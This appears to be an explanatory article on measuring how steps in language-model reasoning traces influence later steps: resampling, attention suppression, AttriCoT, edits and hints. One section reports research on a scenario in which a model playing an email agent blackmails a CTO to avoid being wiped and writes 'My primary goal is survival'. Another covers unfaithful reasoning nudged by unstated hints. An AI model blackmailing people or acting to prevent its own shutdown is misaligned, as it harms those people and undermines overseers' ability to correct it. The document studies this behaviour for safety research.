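A high attention weight does not prove influence, since a head may attend to a sentence without passing on anything that later layers use. The remaining method is an intervention in which Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and ran the model over the rest of the trace as originally written. They measured how much the probabilities changed at each later token, again using the KL divergence, and averaged the logarithm of this divergence over the tokens of each later sentence.

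For example, a researcher could block "2x = 10" and see how the model's next-token probabilities change just before the "5" in "x = 5". If they hardly change, the model had another source for the 5. If the 5 becomes much less likely, the model was using the blocked line.

Blocking access to a sentence is meant to isolate its direct effects. In resampling, a plan can affect the answer through fifty intermediate sentences, all of which may change when the plan changes. Blocking keeps the text of those sentences the same, but their activations still change because the model recomputes them without access to the blocked sentence. The effect is therefore direct only in the sense that it doesn't pass through changes in wording.

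Blocking a step gives the model an unnatural input. If a model writes a plan and then "Let's try that approach", blocking the plan leaves a reference to an approach that the model can no longer look up. The model has never had to process text with a part blocked, and some of the change in its predictions may come from that. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they compare the results with those of resampling, where the model itself writes every alternative.

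### Twenty bits or nineteen?

Bogdan and colleagues show how the methods work together on a problem about how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model calculated 20 bits in sentence 8 and began to express doubt in sentence 9. In sentence 12 it wrote that it should check the result by converting the number, or see whether a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13 it suggested calculating the number's decimal value and finding how many bits it needed.

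The share of rollouts that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Most readers would probably have picked sentence 12 as the most important, since it names the source of the error. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote when they resampled sentence 13. Two of them led to the right answer, and one of those also proposed converting the number to decimal. One of the three that led to a wrong answer included the crucial fact that the first digit is 6, "which in binary is 0110". Forcing the model to answer immediately does not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the sentence contains no result.

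After the change of plan, the model calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal. This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 bits. The model found that this contradicted its earlier answer, rechecked both parts of the calculation, and in sentence 66 suggested that leading zeros don't count.

The receiver heads divided this text into stages. According to Bogdan and Macar, these heads attended strongly to sentences such as 20, which begins the decimal calculation; 34, which introduces the formula for the number of bits; and 42, which recalls the earlier answer of 20. Suppressing attention revealed links between sentences further apart. Blocking attention to sentence 12, the decision to check, markedly affected sentence 43, where the model states the conflicting result, and sentence 66, where it explains the conflict. Bogdan and colleagues call this a tentative circuit, whose parts are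 sentences rather than attention heads or features.

Bogdan and Macar seem to overstate the effect of sentence 13 when they write that it determines the content of all the sentences after it. After the explanation in sentence 66, the model again generated "5×4=20 bits" and the decimal route's answer of 19, followed by a question about which was correct. Not all rollouts reached 19 until after sentence 73.

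### Do the methods agree?

If a few sentences steer a trace, different ways of measuring influence should tend to find the same ones. Bogdan and colleagues compared each pair of methods with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank everything in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
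| Attention suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Attention from receiver heads and attention suppression | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

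But a correlation of 0.2 is of little help in judging an individual sentence. For two randomly chosen links between sentences, the two methods agree on which is stronger about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some or even all of this agreement may come from distance, since sentences close together probably affect each other more on any measure.

How worrying the 0.2 correlation between the methods is depends on how noisy the resampling estimates are. A researcher could check this by splitting the 100 rollouts for each sentence into two halves and correlating the results. If the halves correlated at only 0.4, then 0.2 between the methods would be fairly good. If they correlated at 0.9, the methods would be measuring largely different things.

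In Bogdan and Macar's results, resampling and receiver heads both pick out plans and expressions of uncertainty. But checks attract a lot of attention from receiver heads and have fairly low counterfactual importance, which points to a real difference between the methods. This makes sense if a check is useful for looking up a confirmed result but seldom changes the course of the trace. The base-16 problem has a similar mismatch, because sentence 13 is not among the sentences they mention as attracting strong attention. It seems best to treat the methods as measuring different things, and not to count a finding about a particular sentence as confirmed because one method generally supports another.

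All of these figures come from twenty traces on ten mathematics problems, and the attention suppression tests did not include the Llama model. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. They also acknowledge a harder problem, that a trace may have several routes to the same sentence. If the model hadn't thought of converting to decimal in sentence 13, it might have done so in sentence 20. Resampling would then give sentence 13 a low score even though it led to the conversion in the original trace. Resilience, or how readily a model brings back a missing step, needs a separate measure.

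### AttriCoT: a cheaper, local measure

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ask how much each earlier part of a single trace contributed to the exact words of a later part. This is useful to someone reading one trace, who may not care what the model would have written in others. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units. In their experiments, the reasoning units are usually blocks of text between blank lines, which can be longer than a sentence.

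AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time and measures how the probability of each later unit changes. This requires no new text, because one run of the network gives the probability of every token in an existing passage. A trace with 150 units therefore takes about 150 runs, while resampling takes a separate run for each of millions of new tokens.

The results go into a structural causal model, which has one equation for each unit t:

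average log-probability of unit t = γ + Σⱼ βⱼ × (1 if earlier unit j is present, 0 if not)

where γ is a constant and βⱼ is the importance of unit j. Suppose the tokens of "x = 5" have an average log-probability of −0.2 with the full text and −1.4 without "2x = 10" (invented figures). Then "2x = 10" has an importance of 1.2 for "x = 5".

In the default version, fitting the equation gives the same results as this subtraction, because there are as many distinct measurements as unknowns. The equation assumes that the effects of different units add up, but deleting one unit at a time can't show whether that is true.

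The assumption would fail when several sentences contain the same information. By the time the model in the base-16 problem wrote that 419,430 is less than 524,288, the number 419,430 had already appeared in seven earlier sentences. Deleting any one of them would probably change very little, so each would get a low score, although the model clearly needed to get the number from somewhere. Wei and colleagues also tested a version that deletes random pairs of units in addition to single units, which improved their results on grade-school problems by less than 1%. Such redundancy might be rare, but this small improvement is weak evidence of that. 100 units form 4,950 pairs, and this version would try only 100 of them, so it would usually miss the pairs that matter.

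Sentence 13 would probably get a low score for the final answer too. If the calculation of 19 bits is still in the text, the model can read the answer from there, even without seeing the plan that led to it. This is consistent with the high score from resampling, because the plan determined which calculation the model would write.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with the closest equivalent to attention suppression, a version of Bogdan and colleagues' method that deletes sentences instead of blocking attention to them. For each unit, they removed the earlier units that each method ranked highest, up to 20%, and measured how much less likely the later unit became. A better ranking should produce a larger drop. Across four models and five sets of problems, AttriCoT did better in all but one case. It led by 3% to 19% on grade-school problems, but the two methods were almost level on logic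 puzzles.

The test favours AttriCoT because it scores a ranking by how much deletion lowers the probability of the original words, the same quantity AttriCoT measures. The older method measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens. Wei and colleagues also found that the older method's published description includes a logarithm that its code leaves out. They found that the method worked better without the logarithm, so they used that version for most of the comparison. They didn't test resampling, and their results don't show which sentences decide the answer.

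They also asked language models to read each trace and list the earlier units that mattered most for a later one. These lists did much worse, even when they came from the model that wrote the trace or from a much larger model. This fits Bogdan and Macar's warning that people often misjudge which sentences are important by reading alone.

AttriCoT's scores also show that, on average, a unit most influences the few units right after it and has much less influence on those further away. Reliance on the prompt is high at first, declines as the model builds up its own reasoning, and rises again in the middle or later part of the trace. Wei and colleagues suggest that by then the model has an answer and is checking it against the question, but they have not confirmed this. The base-16 trace has a moment like this in sentence 73, where the model returns to the question while still undecided between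 19 and 20.

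## When a step is repeated, edited or caused by something unstated

Resampling can underestimate the importance of a step such as the plan to convert 66666 to decimal, because the model may propose the same conversion later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues address this by removing the idea each time it reappears.

### Removing an idea until it stays away

The researchers resample the trace from the position of the chosen sentence and find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median similarity, in their experiments), they resample from that match. They repeat this until no close match appears or they reach a set limit. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its idea survives. Suppose the conversion returns at sentence 20. The researchers resample from there, and it returns at sentence 31. They resample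 again and it doesn't return, so the original sentence has a resilience of 2.

This procedure also allows a stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same formula as counterfactual importance, but counts the rollouts without the sentence only if nothing similar appears anywhere later in the reasoning.

The difference can be large. Suppose that with the plan to convert, the model answers 19 in 80% of rollouts and 20 in the rest. Without the plan, the conversion still appears later in 60 of 100 rollouts, and the model answers 19 in 80% of those. It never converts the number in the other 40, and answers 19 in only 20% of those. Across all 100 rollouts, it answers 19 56% of the time, so the basic importance is about 0.15 nats. Using only the 40 rollouts without any conversion, the importance is about 0.83 nats.

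### Do models blackmail people to save themselves?

Macar and colleagues used both measures on a scenario that Lynch and others designed to test whether AI agents would harm the people they work for. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is going to wipe it at 5 pm, in seven minutes, and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and may first write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

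To test whether such a sentence states the motive, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models: two Qwen models, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further. They generated 100 rollouts for each sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

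Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, and their content disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, a divergence of that size would mean a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Plans, such as emailing Kyle to make clear that his affair would come out, had more influence. The basic measure had scored all types of sentence about the same, so the difference appeared only when the researchers required the idea to stay absent.

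The result for plans is less informative than it looks. A plan to threaten Kyle nearly states the outcome, so rollouts that never include such a plan will naturally contain little blackmail. The stricter measure also selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the change. A model that decided early to accept the shutdown would have no reason to mention Kyle's affair, and the measure would then count an effect of that decision as an effect of the missing sentence. This kind of selection would probably raise scores more often than lower them, which makes the near-zero score for self-preservation more convincing. The labelling rules also make that score more convincing, because they counted a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation.

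Macar and colleagues also found that inserting self-preservation sentences at various points barely changed the blackmail rate. They suggest that such sentences are rationalisations after the fact.

But a model could act to preserve itself without writing that it wants to. The prompt tells Alex about the wipe and asks it to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and both remain in the prompt when a sentence about survival is removed from the reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and accept that it isn't definitive, since their measures can't detect a motive that exists only in the activations. They argue that it still counts against self-preservation, because in a complicated scenario a model usually has to write down its goals to reason with them, and writing this one down made no difference. The result is good evidence, at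 least in this scenario, that these sentences didn't cause the blackmail, but much weaker evidence that a drive for survival played no part.

### Sentences the model would not have written

Researchers can also insert their own sentence and see what the model does next. Macar and colleagues call such an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

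The researchers compared on-policy and off-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or alternatives, or told the model to pause or question its approach. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, from other models' traces, or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy edits, the researchers let the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the sentences that had the intended meaning.

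Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail or whistleblow. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they stopped the behaviour completely. Macar and colleagues also classified what happened after each insertion by comparing the next 128 characters with the previous 128.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
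|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

The model ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But in the blackmail scenario, all four kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan at nearly the same rate, so these local effects can't explain why only the resampled sentences had much effect on the outcome. The model may have drifted back to its original plan after an off-policy edit, or the plan may have changed in an unhelpful direction. In one trace, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?", and the model turned from Kyle's passcode to the idea of using his affair against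 him. This changed the plan but, if anything, made blackmail more likely.

### "Not me" or "not relevant"?

In a talk on the work, Macar and colleagues proposed that off-policy text triggers error correction because the model treats it as "not me" or "not relevant". Their examples fit the "not relevant" explanation well. In one, the model ignored the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" and went on discussing Kyle's keycard. In another, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" applied directly to this idea, and the model switched to writing to the board about the risks of the shutdown. The resampled sentence may have worked better simply because it clearly responded to a specific idea.

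Other evidence also makes "not me" less likely. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large open models that someone might have altered their reasoning and asked whether this had happened. Half of the traces were altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models usually did only slightly better, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the last half of the trace or replaced all of it with another model's. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers told the models the kind of change and asked where it was. The models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one benchmark, but found a paraphrased or missing step only a few percent of the time.

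A model may still react to foreign text that it can't report noticing. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited correct reasoning traces from nine open models in seven ways and let each model continue. The edits included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and a correct step from a different model. The models usually still got the right answer. About 15% of the sentences in their reasoning normally expressed doubt. This share rose right after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least after harmless edits, but even a correct step from another model could make a model write "Wait" before agreeing with it.

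Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model reword the trace up to a certain point without changing its meaning. This removed many of the hesitations, and the model being tested then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of its sentences. Its accuracy also fell more consistently than after any other edit. If a researcher paraphrases a trace to test whether its exact wording matters, the answer may therefore change because the new text expresses less doubt, even if the model takes the same information from both versions.

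### What this means for older experiments

Earlier researchers, including Lanham and others in 2023, often edited traces by hand and checked whether the answer changed. If it does, the model depended on something about the text, possibly its style. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model that still answers 5 after the edited line "2x = 12" may have recalled the answer, or it may have read the line, found that it contradicted "2x + 3 = 13", and corrected it. In the second case, the model used its written reasoning, but the test result makes it look as if it didn't.

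The criticism may apply less to mathematics. When Macar and colleagues repeated their comparison on problems from the MATH dataset, the model ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences and 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also changed the immediate plan more often (64.7% of cases, compared with 55.1%). Resampled sentences scored slightly higher for the size of their local effect (3.84, compared with 3.49, on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than objections to a strategy do.

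Researchers can't always avoid off-policy edits, since a capable model rarely makes a mistake like "2x = 12" on its own. Before they interpret the answer, the best they can do is check whether the model visibly corrected the edit.

### A hint that the trace never mentions

A model's reasoning can also depend on something the model never states. Researchers often create this situation by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They also use such hints to measure how faithful the reasoning is. Macar and colleagues wanted to know where in the reasoning the hint has its effect.

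Researchers gave DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with hints that favoured a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

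They then transplanted the first i sentences of this trace into a prompt that had the same question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The cumulative effect of those sentences is

effect(i) = P(hinted answer | first i sentences) − P(hinted answer | no sentences)

where both probabilities are for the prompt without the hint. The group's earlier post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives an example. If the model picks the wrong answer 10% of the time by itself and 30% of the time after the first 8 sentences of a 30-sentence trace, those sentences have an effect of 20 percentage points. Because the hint is no longer in the prompt, it can influence the new answer only through the transplanted text. Macar and colleagues compare the method to activation patching, except that it moves text between runs instead of activations.

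As they transplanted more sentences, the hinted answer usually became gradually more common, with no jump at any one sentence. They call this nudged reasoning. In their account, the model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to mention or whether to recheck a claim, and the hint slightly biases each one. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to question itself. The post adds that reduced error correction explained only part of the effect.

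In Haiku's cosine example, the hint determined a single number, but the traces for the hinted questions may contain no particular false statement for a reader to find. When the group informally asked other models to find the flaw in these traces, even the strongest models often agreed with the reasoning, although they could easily answer the same questions alone.

### How much of the rise comes from the hint?

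Some of the rise was inevitable because every transplanted trace ended in the hinted answer. A model given most of a trace would tend to reach the same answer, whatever had produced the trace.

A 2026 blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, describes transplanting the 14-billion-parameter model's traces into two much smaller models. In the one that DeepSeek had also distilled from R1, complete traces written with a hint raised the hinted answer from 30% to 93%, and correct traces written without a hint raised the correct answer from 33% to 91%. Qwen3-1.7B also followed both kinds of trace about equally, and when it resisted a trace, it was usually because it already favoured a different answer. The smaller models therefore seem to follow a trace towards its conclusion whether or not a hint biased it. The author also found that the 47 entries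 in the published problem set covered only 38 different questions, so the original study may have slightly fewer independent cases than it appears to.

The gradual shape of the rise is therefore the more interesting result, but it needs a control too. The researchers could transplant traces in which the 14-billion-parameter model reached the same wrong answers without a hint. If the rise were just as gradual, its shape would reflect how this model generally reasons towards an answer, and we could learn little about hints from it.

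There is some more direct evidence for nudging. According to the group's 2025 post, the sentences that most raised the probability of the hinted answer tended to be ones that the hint had made more likely. Hints usually fail to change the model's answer, which suggests a bias in the reasoning more than a decision made in advance. But the group said in the post that it had not systematically tested whether each nudge is small.

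### One résumé, several names

The same approach can be used to study social bias. Models judge identical résumés differently depending on the candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender, and their reasoning almost never mentions either. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's decision was far from certain and varied only the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman.

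Instead of studying a few traces intensively, they generated 500 for each résumé and name and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. The effect of a cluster C is

effect(C) = average of [ P(yes | text including the sentence) − P(yes | text before it) ]

over the sentences in C. A single rollout says almost nothing about one sentence, but the average over many similar sentences can be fairly precise.

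The largest effects were only a few percentage points. Noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by as much as 7.5 points, perhaps because it made clear that the model's answer wasn't the final hiring decision. For one résumé, noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered that chance by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a "no" but had a tiny effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A researcher who only looked at which sentences go with which decisions would have ranked it among the most influential.

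The effects also depended on context. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified tended to discourage an interview. But the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of a "yes" for four of the eight résumés. The model may already have noted the candidate's seniority by then and been about to argue that it didn't matter.

Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man. The correlation was statistically significant but small (r = 0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation between clusters. A separate regression estimated that differences in which sentences appeared could account for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups, averaged over the eight résumés. This estimate is less reliable because the regression did not use resampling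 and was significant for only five résumés. If the clusters included sentences that stated the decision, those sentences would account for much of the difference without explaining it.

### Mapping a thousand traces

The résumé study combines sentences from many traces but doesn't describe the routes the traces take. Other researchers tried to map these routes by generating 1,000 traces for one prompt and turning them into a graph. They split each trace into short pieces and grouped pieces with the same meaning, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Each group is a node, and each trace is a path through the nodes. An embedding model does most of the grouping, and a language model decides the borderline cases. The graphs are about 35 times smaller than the original traces, but some are still so tangled that the researchers could see no obvious structure in them.

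To test whether the graphs preserved anything useful, the researchers used them to predict how often the model would reach the right answer from an unfinished trace. They took about 100 partial traces for each prompt, continued each one 150 times, and recorded the share of correct answers. To predict this share from the graph, they found the 20 complete traces whose paths best matched the partial one and took a weighted average of their outcomes. Nodes that nearly always led to the same answer counted for more in the matching.

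They tuned the method on one problem and tested it on six puzzles. On average, its predictions were the most accurate, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro did about as well when given 20 of the traces to read. Always guessing 50% was more accurate than simpler methods that compared the text of traces without grouping it.

But the graph's advantage over these simpler methods came from partial traces whose outcome was nearly settled. When right and wrong answers were both still fairly likely, with at least 30% of continuations ending in each, the simpler methods had smaller errors. This was mostly because they nearly always predicted something between 30% and 50%, which is close to the truth in such cases. None of the methods predicted very well. The graph therefore preserves some information about where a trace is heading, but it was least useful at the points where the next few steps mattered most.

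The researchers also mapped the traces more coarsely, by strategy. A language model read about 100 traces, listed the main strategies and suggested keywords for each, which the researchers then used to label every trace. In the base-16 problem, they found the two familiar strategies, and many traces switched between them several times. This suggests that the plan to convert to decimal could be quite resilient, since a model that keeps switching between two strategies has many chances to return to one after a researcher removes it.

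## Whether either kind of explanation shows why a step follows

Researchers who map many traces of the base-16 problem can see how often a model switches from counting four bits per digit to converting the number to decimal. An attribution graph could also show them which features made the first word of the new plan likely. Even with both, they would not know whether the model wrote the new plan because of what it had already written.

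The argument that component-level explanations cannot tell them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A component-level explanation accounts for the probabilities of the next token in one forward pass, given the text so far.
2. A step usually consists of many tokens. The software samples each one and feeds it back to the model.
3. To ask why a step follows is to ask why the model wrote this content rather than something else, and whether it did so because the earlier content supports it.
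4. So a list of component-level explanations, one per token, does not answer the question.

The argument is right about a bare list of components, but it doesn't show that studying components doesn't help. A similar argument also applies against methods that measure how one sentence influences another.

### What the forward passes contain

Most circuits and attribution graphs explain one token at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build this limit into their definition of the field. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a continuous chain of causes, and makes predictions that could turn out false. They call the network alone a model, and the network plus a sampling method, even a simple one, a system. A chain of thought therefore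 comes from a system, and they expect explanations of the model alone to fall short for systems that run extra loops of computation while producing an answer.

But they regard the focus on models as a product of the field's history, and they can imagine a causal account of a whole system. Some work on components already covers many forward passes. For example, Hu and colleagues changed how a model wrote entire traces by removing the features that promote "wait".

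A more serious objection is that the forward passes and the sampling contain every causal fact there is. The probability of a whole step is just a product of next-token probabilities:

P(step) = p(t₁ | text) × p(t₂ | text, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | text, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If a researcher has explained every factor, it is hard to see what could be missing, except perhaps a summary of the explanations.

This is true of the network, but not of the passes in one trace. Suppose that after "2x + 3 = 13, so" the model gives the token "2" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" a probability of 0.3. The passes that produced "2x = 10" include the 0.3, but they don't show what would have come after "subtract", because the model never processed that text. If three tokens were plausible at each of ten positions, there would be 59,049 possible steps, and the trace contains one of them. The weights determine what the model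 would do in the other cases, but a researcher has to run the model to find out, as in resampling.

Chance is also part of why a step follows. A full explanation could show why "2" was twice as likely as "subtract", but the model wrote "2" on this occasion because of a random draw, which no explanation at any level can account for further.

The gap between a token and a step is small in a line such as "so x = 5" or in Haiku's cosine example. It is much wider in a plan, because the model could have phrased the same plan in many ways.

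### Why a summary can add something

A summary may be more than a convenience for people who can't follow billions of operations. The neuroscientist David Marr gave a reason to think so when he distinguished three levels at which to analyse a system that processes information. In the running example, the computational level describes the problem, which is to find the x that makes the equation true. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, such as subtracting 3 and halving the result. The implementation level describes what carries out the procedure.

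Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that we understand a language model's hardware and matrix multiplications very well, but not the cognitive procedure behind its decisions. Someone could list every multiplication that led to the 5 and still not know whether the model had subtracted and halved.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers the objection that algorithmic facts are enough to predict and explain everything an AI system does. He replies that such an explanation might be too hard for people to understand, that it would predict the system's actions without showing why it performed them, and that it could miss generalisations. The first reply concerns the limits of human understanding, and the second assumes what is in dispute, since someone who thinks "why" is only a question about causes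 would say that a complete causal account answers it.

Chen and colleagues note that different heads can carry out the same algorithm at different stages of training, which strengthens the point about generalisations. Suppose one head brings forward the 10 in an early version of a model and a different head does so in a later version. The two lists of components differ, but "the model halves the number on the right" is true of both versions and predicts that both will answer 6 after "2x = 12". A researcher with only the lists might not notice that the versions have anything in common.

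A summary still has to be true of the components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate stages also match the model's activations. If a model had memorised all its answers, the explanation "it subtracts 3 and then halves" could still predict every one, which would make it behaviourally faithful but wrong about how the model worked.

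Researchers also can't assume that enough low-level findings will add up to a summary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the problem to thermodynamics, whose laws physicists may or may not be able to derive from particle physics. They also argue that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer needs less precision than an engineer who has to guarantee that it never will.

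### Choosing between explanations

If several summaries fit, researchers need grounds for preferring one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from the philosophy of science. They give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts observations that nobody used in making it. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes would make it fit the data less well or make it more complicated.

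The explanation that the model wrote "x = 5" because a line like that usually comes next is easy to vary, since it would account for "x = 6" just as well. The explanation that the model halved the 10 rules out 6 and predicts, before anyone has checked, that the answer will change if the 10 does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that connect observations to one another, and they give a measure of this:

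co-explanation = log P(all observations | E) − Σᵢ log P(observation i | E)

where E is the explanation. Suppose a researcher changes the middle line to 2x = 12, 14, 16 and 18 in four runs, and the model answers 6, 7, 8 and 9. On one hypothesis, the model either always uses the line or never does, with equal probability. Each answer then has a probability of 0.5, and so do all four together. In base-2 logarithms, co-explanation is −1 − (−4) = 3 bits. On a rival hypothesis, each answer is a separate accident with a probability of 0.5. All four together then have a probability of 0.0625, and co-explanation is zero.

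Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that, by these standards, circuit research does well at making testable claims but poorly at connecting them. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, do not favor explanations that reuse parts across related tasks, and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, are an exception because models seem to use them for many tasks.

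A list of every forward pass does worst on simplicity. It resembles what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a brute-force proof, which establishes a model's accuracy by running the model on every possible input. The result is exact but compresses nothing. A good explanation of the mechanism should let researchers prove nearly as much with far less computation. They have done this for small models, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger ones.

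Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard their criteria as signs of truth, but simplicity is weak evidence about a network that nobody designed to be simple. It is better treated as a reason to test an explanation early. For example, the simplest account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 is that it adds the units, carries the 1 and adds the tens, as children learn to do. The attribution graph showed a messier process, with separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer.

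### From concepts to propositions

The third premise also concerns content, and a list of active features doesn't fully specify the content of a step. Features for 2, x and 10 could all be active on both "2x = 10" and "10x = 2". Chalmers makes the same point with "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". He argues that researchers need to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to them, such as whether it treats them as true, as goals or as suppositions. A model that writes "x = 5" may be stating its conclusion or trying out a value to see whether it works.

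He calls this project propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. Two of his proposed extensions correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of explanation. Mechanism logging would record the internal processes responsible for each attitude, while reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. A reason log would link "x = 5" to "2x = 10" if the model calculated the 5, or to the original equation if the model recalled the answer.

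Some existing methods recover parts of such a log. Chalmers describes a network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could detect from its activations whether a black tile was on a particular square. When researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white tile there. In another study, Feng and others used "binding probes" to match names with countries and so recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, not just the concepts of Greg and Italy. These methods work in small artificial settings where researchers already know which propositions to look for and whether they are true. Researchers would usually know much less about the propositions in a trace about a hard mathematics problem.

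A model might not have beliefs, but Chalmers thinks the project can avoid that dispute by using a broader notion of attitude. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this broader sense, because it represents the current temperature and has a target.

In reason logging, Chalmers would record a link whenever an earlier attitude plays a substantial role in forming a later one. But an intermediate step like "2x = 10" could play a substantial role simply by giving the model more forward passes in which to recall the answer. The log would then correctly identify the step as a cause of the answer, but misleadingly present it as the model's reason for the answer.

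### What "because" requires

Philosophers have discussed this problem for human beliefs under the name "the basing relation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the relation holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. Having a good reason is not enough, because the person may hold the belief for some other reason. A cause is not enough either. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but it isn't her reason for holding them.

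Bondy (2017) explains in *Epistemic basing relation* that a reason can cause a belief that doesn't rest on it. He describes several alternatives to a purely causal account. On the dispositional account, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. Researchers test something close to this when they change "2x = 10" to "2x = 12" and see whether the answer changes.

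On this view, "because" may require only sensitivity to the right changes. Pafla and colleagues describe a clinic that uses a simple formula to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. It gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a high level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and it deducts 1 if there is a clear cause other than the heart. Patients need at least 2 points to be sent. One patient over 65 with an abnormal heart trace has 1.5 points, and then a high troponin result raises the total to 2.5. A nurse explains the decision by citing the heart trace and the troponin. She is right to leave out age, because the patient would have had enough points without it, and we can tell this without asking whether the formula regards a heart trace as evidence.

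Pafla and colleagues use the case to argue that a useful explanation gives people something they can check and act on. They doubt that looking inside a language model provides this. The case also suggests a modest standard for reasoning steps. A step follows from an earlier one if it changes when the earlier content changes in a relevant way, and stays the same when only the wording changes. If a model writes 5 after "2x = 10", it should write 6 after "2x = 12" and still write 5 after "10 = 2x".

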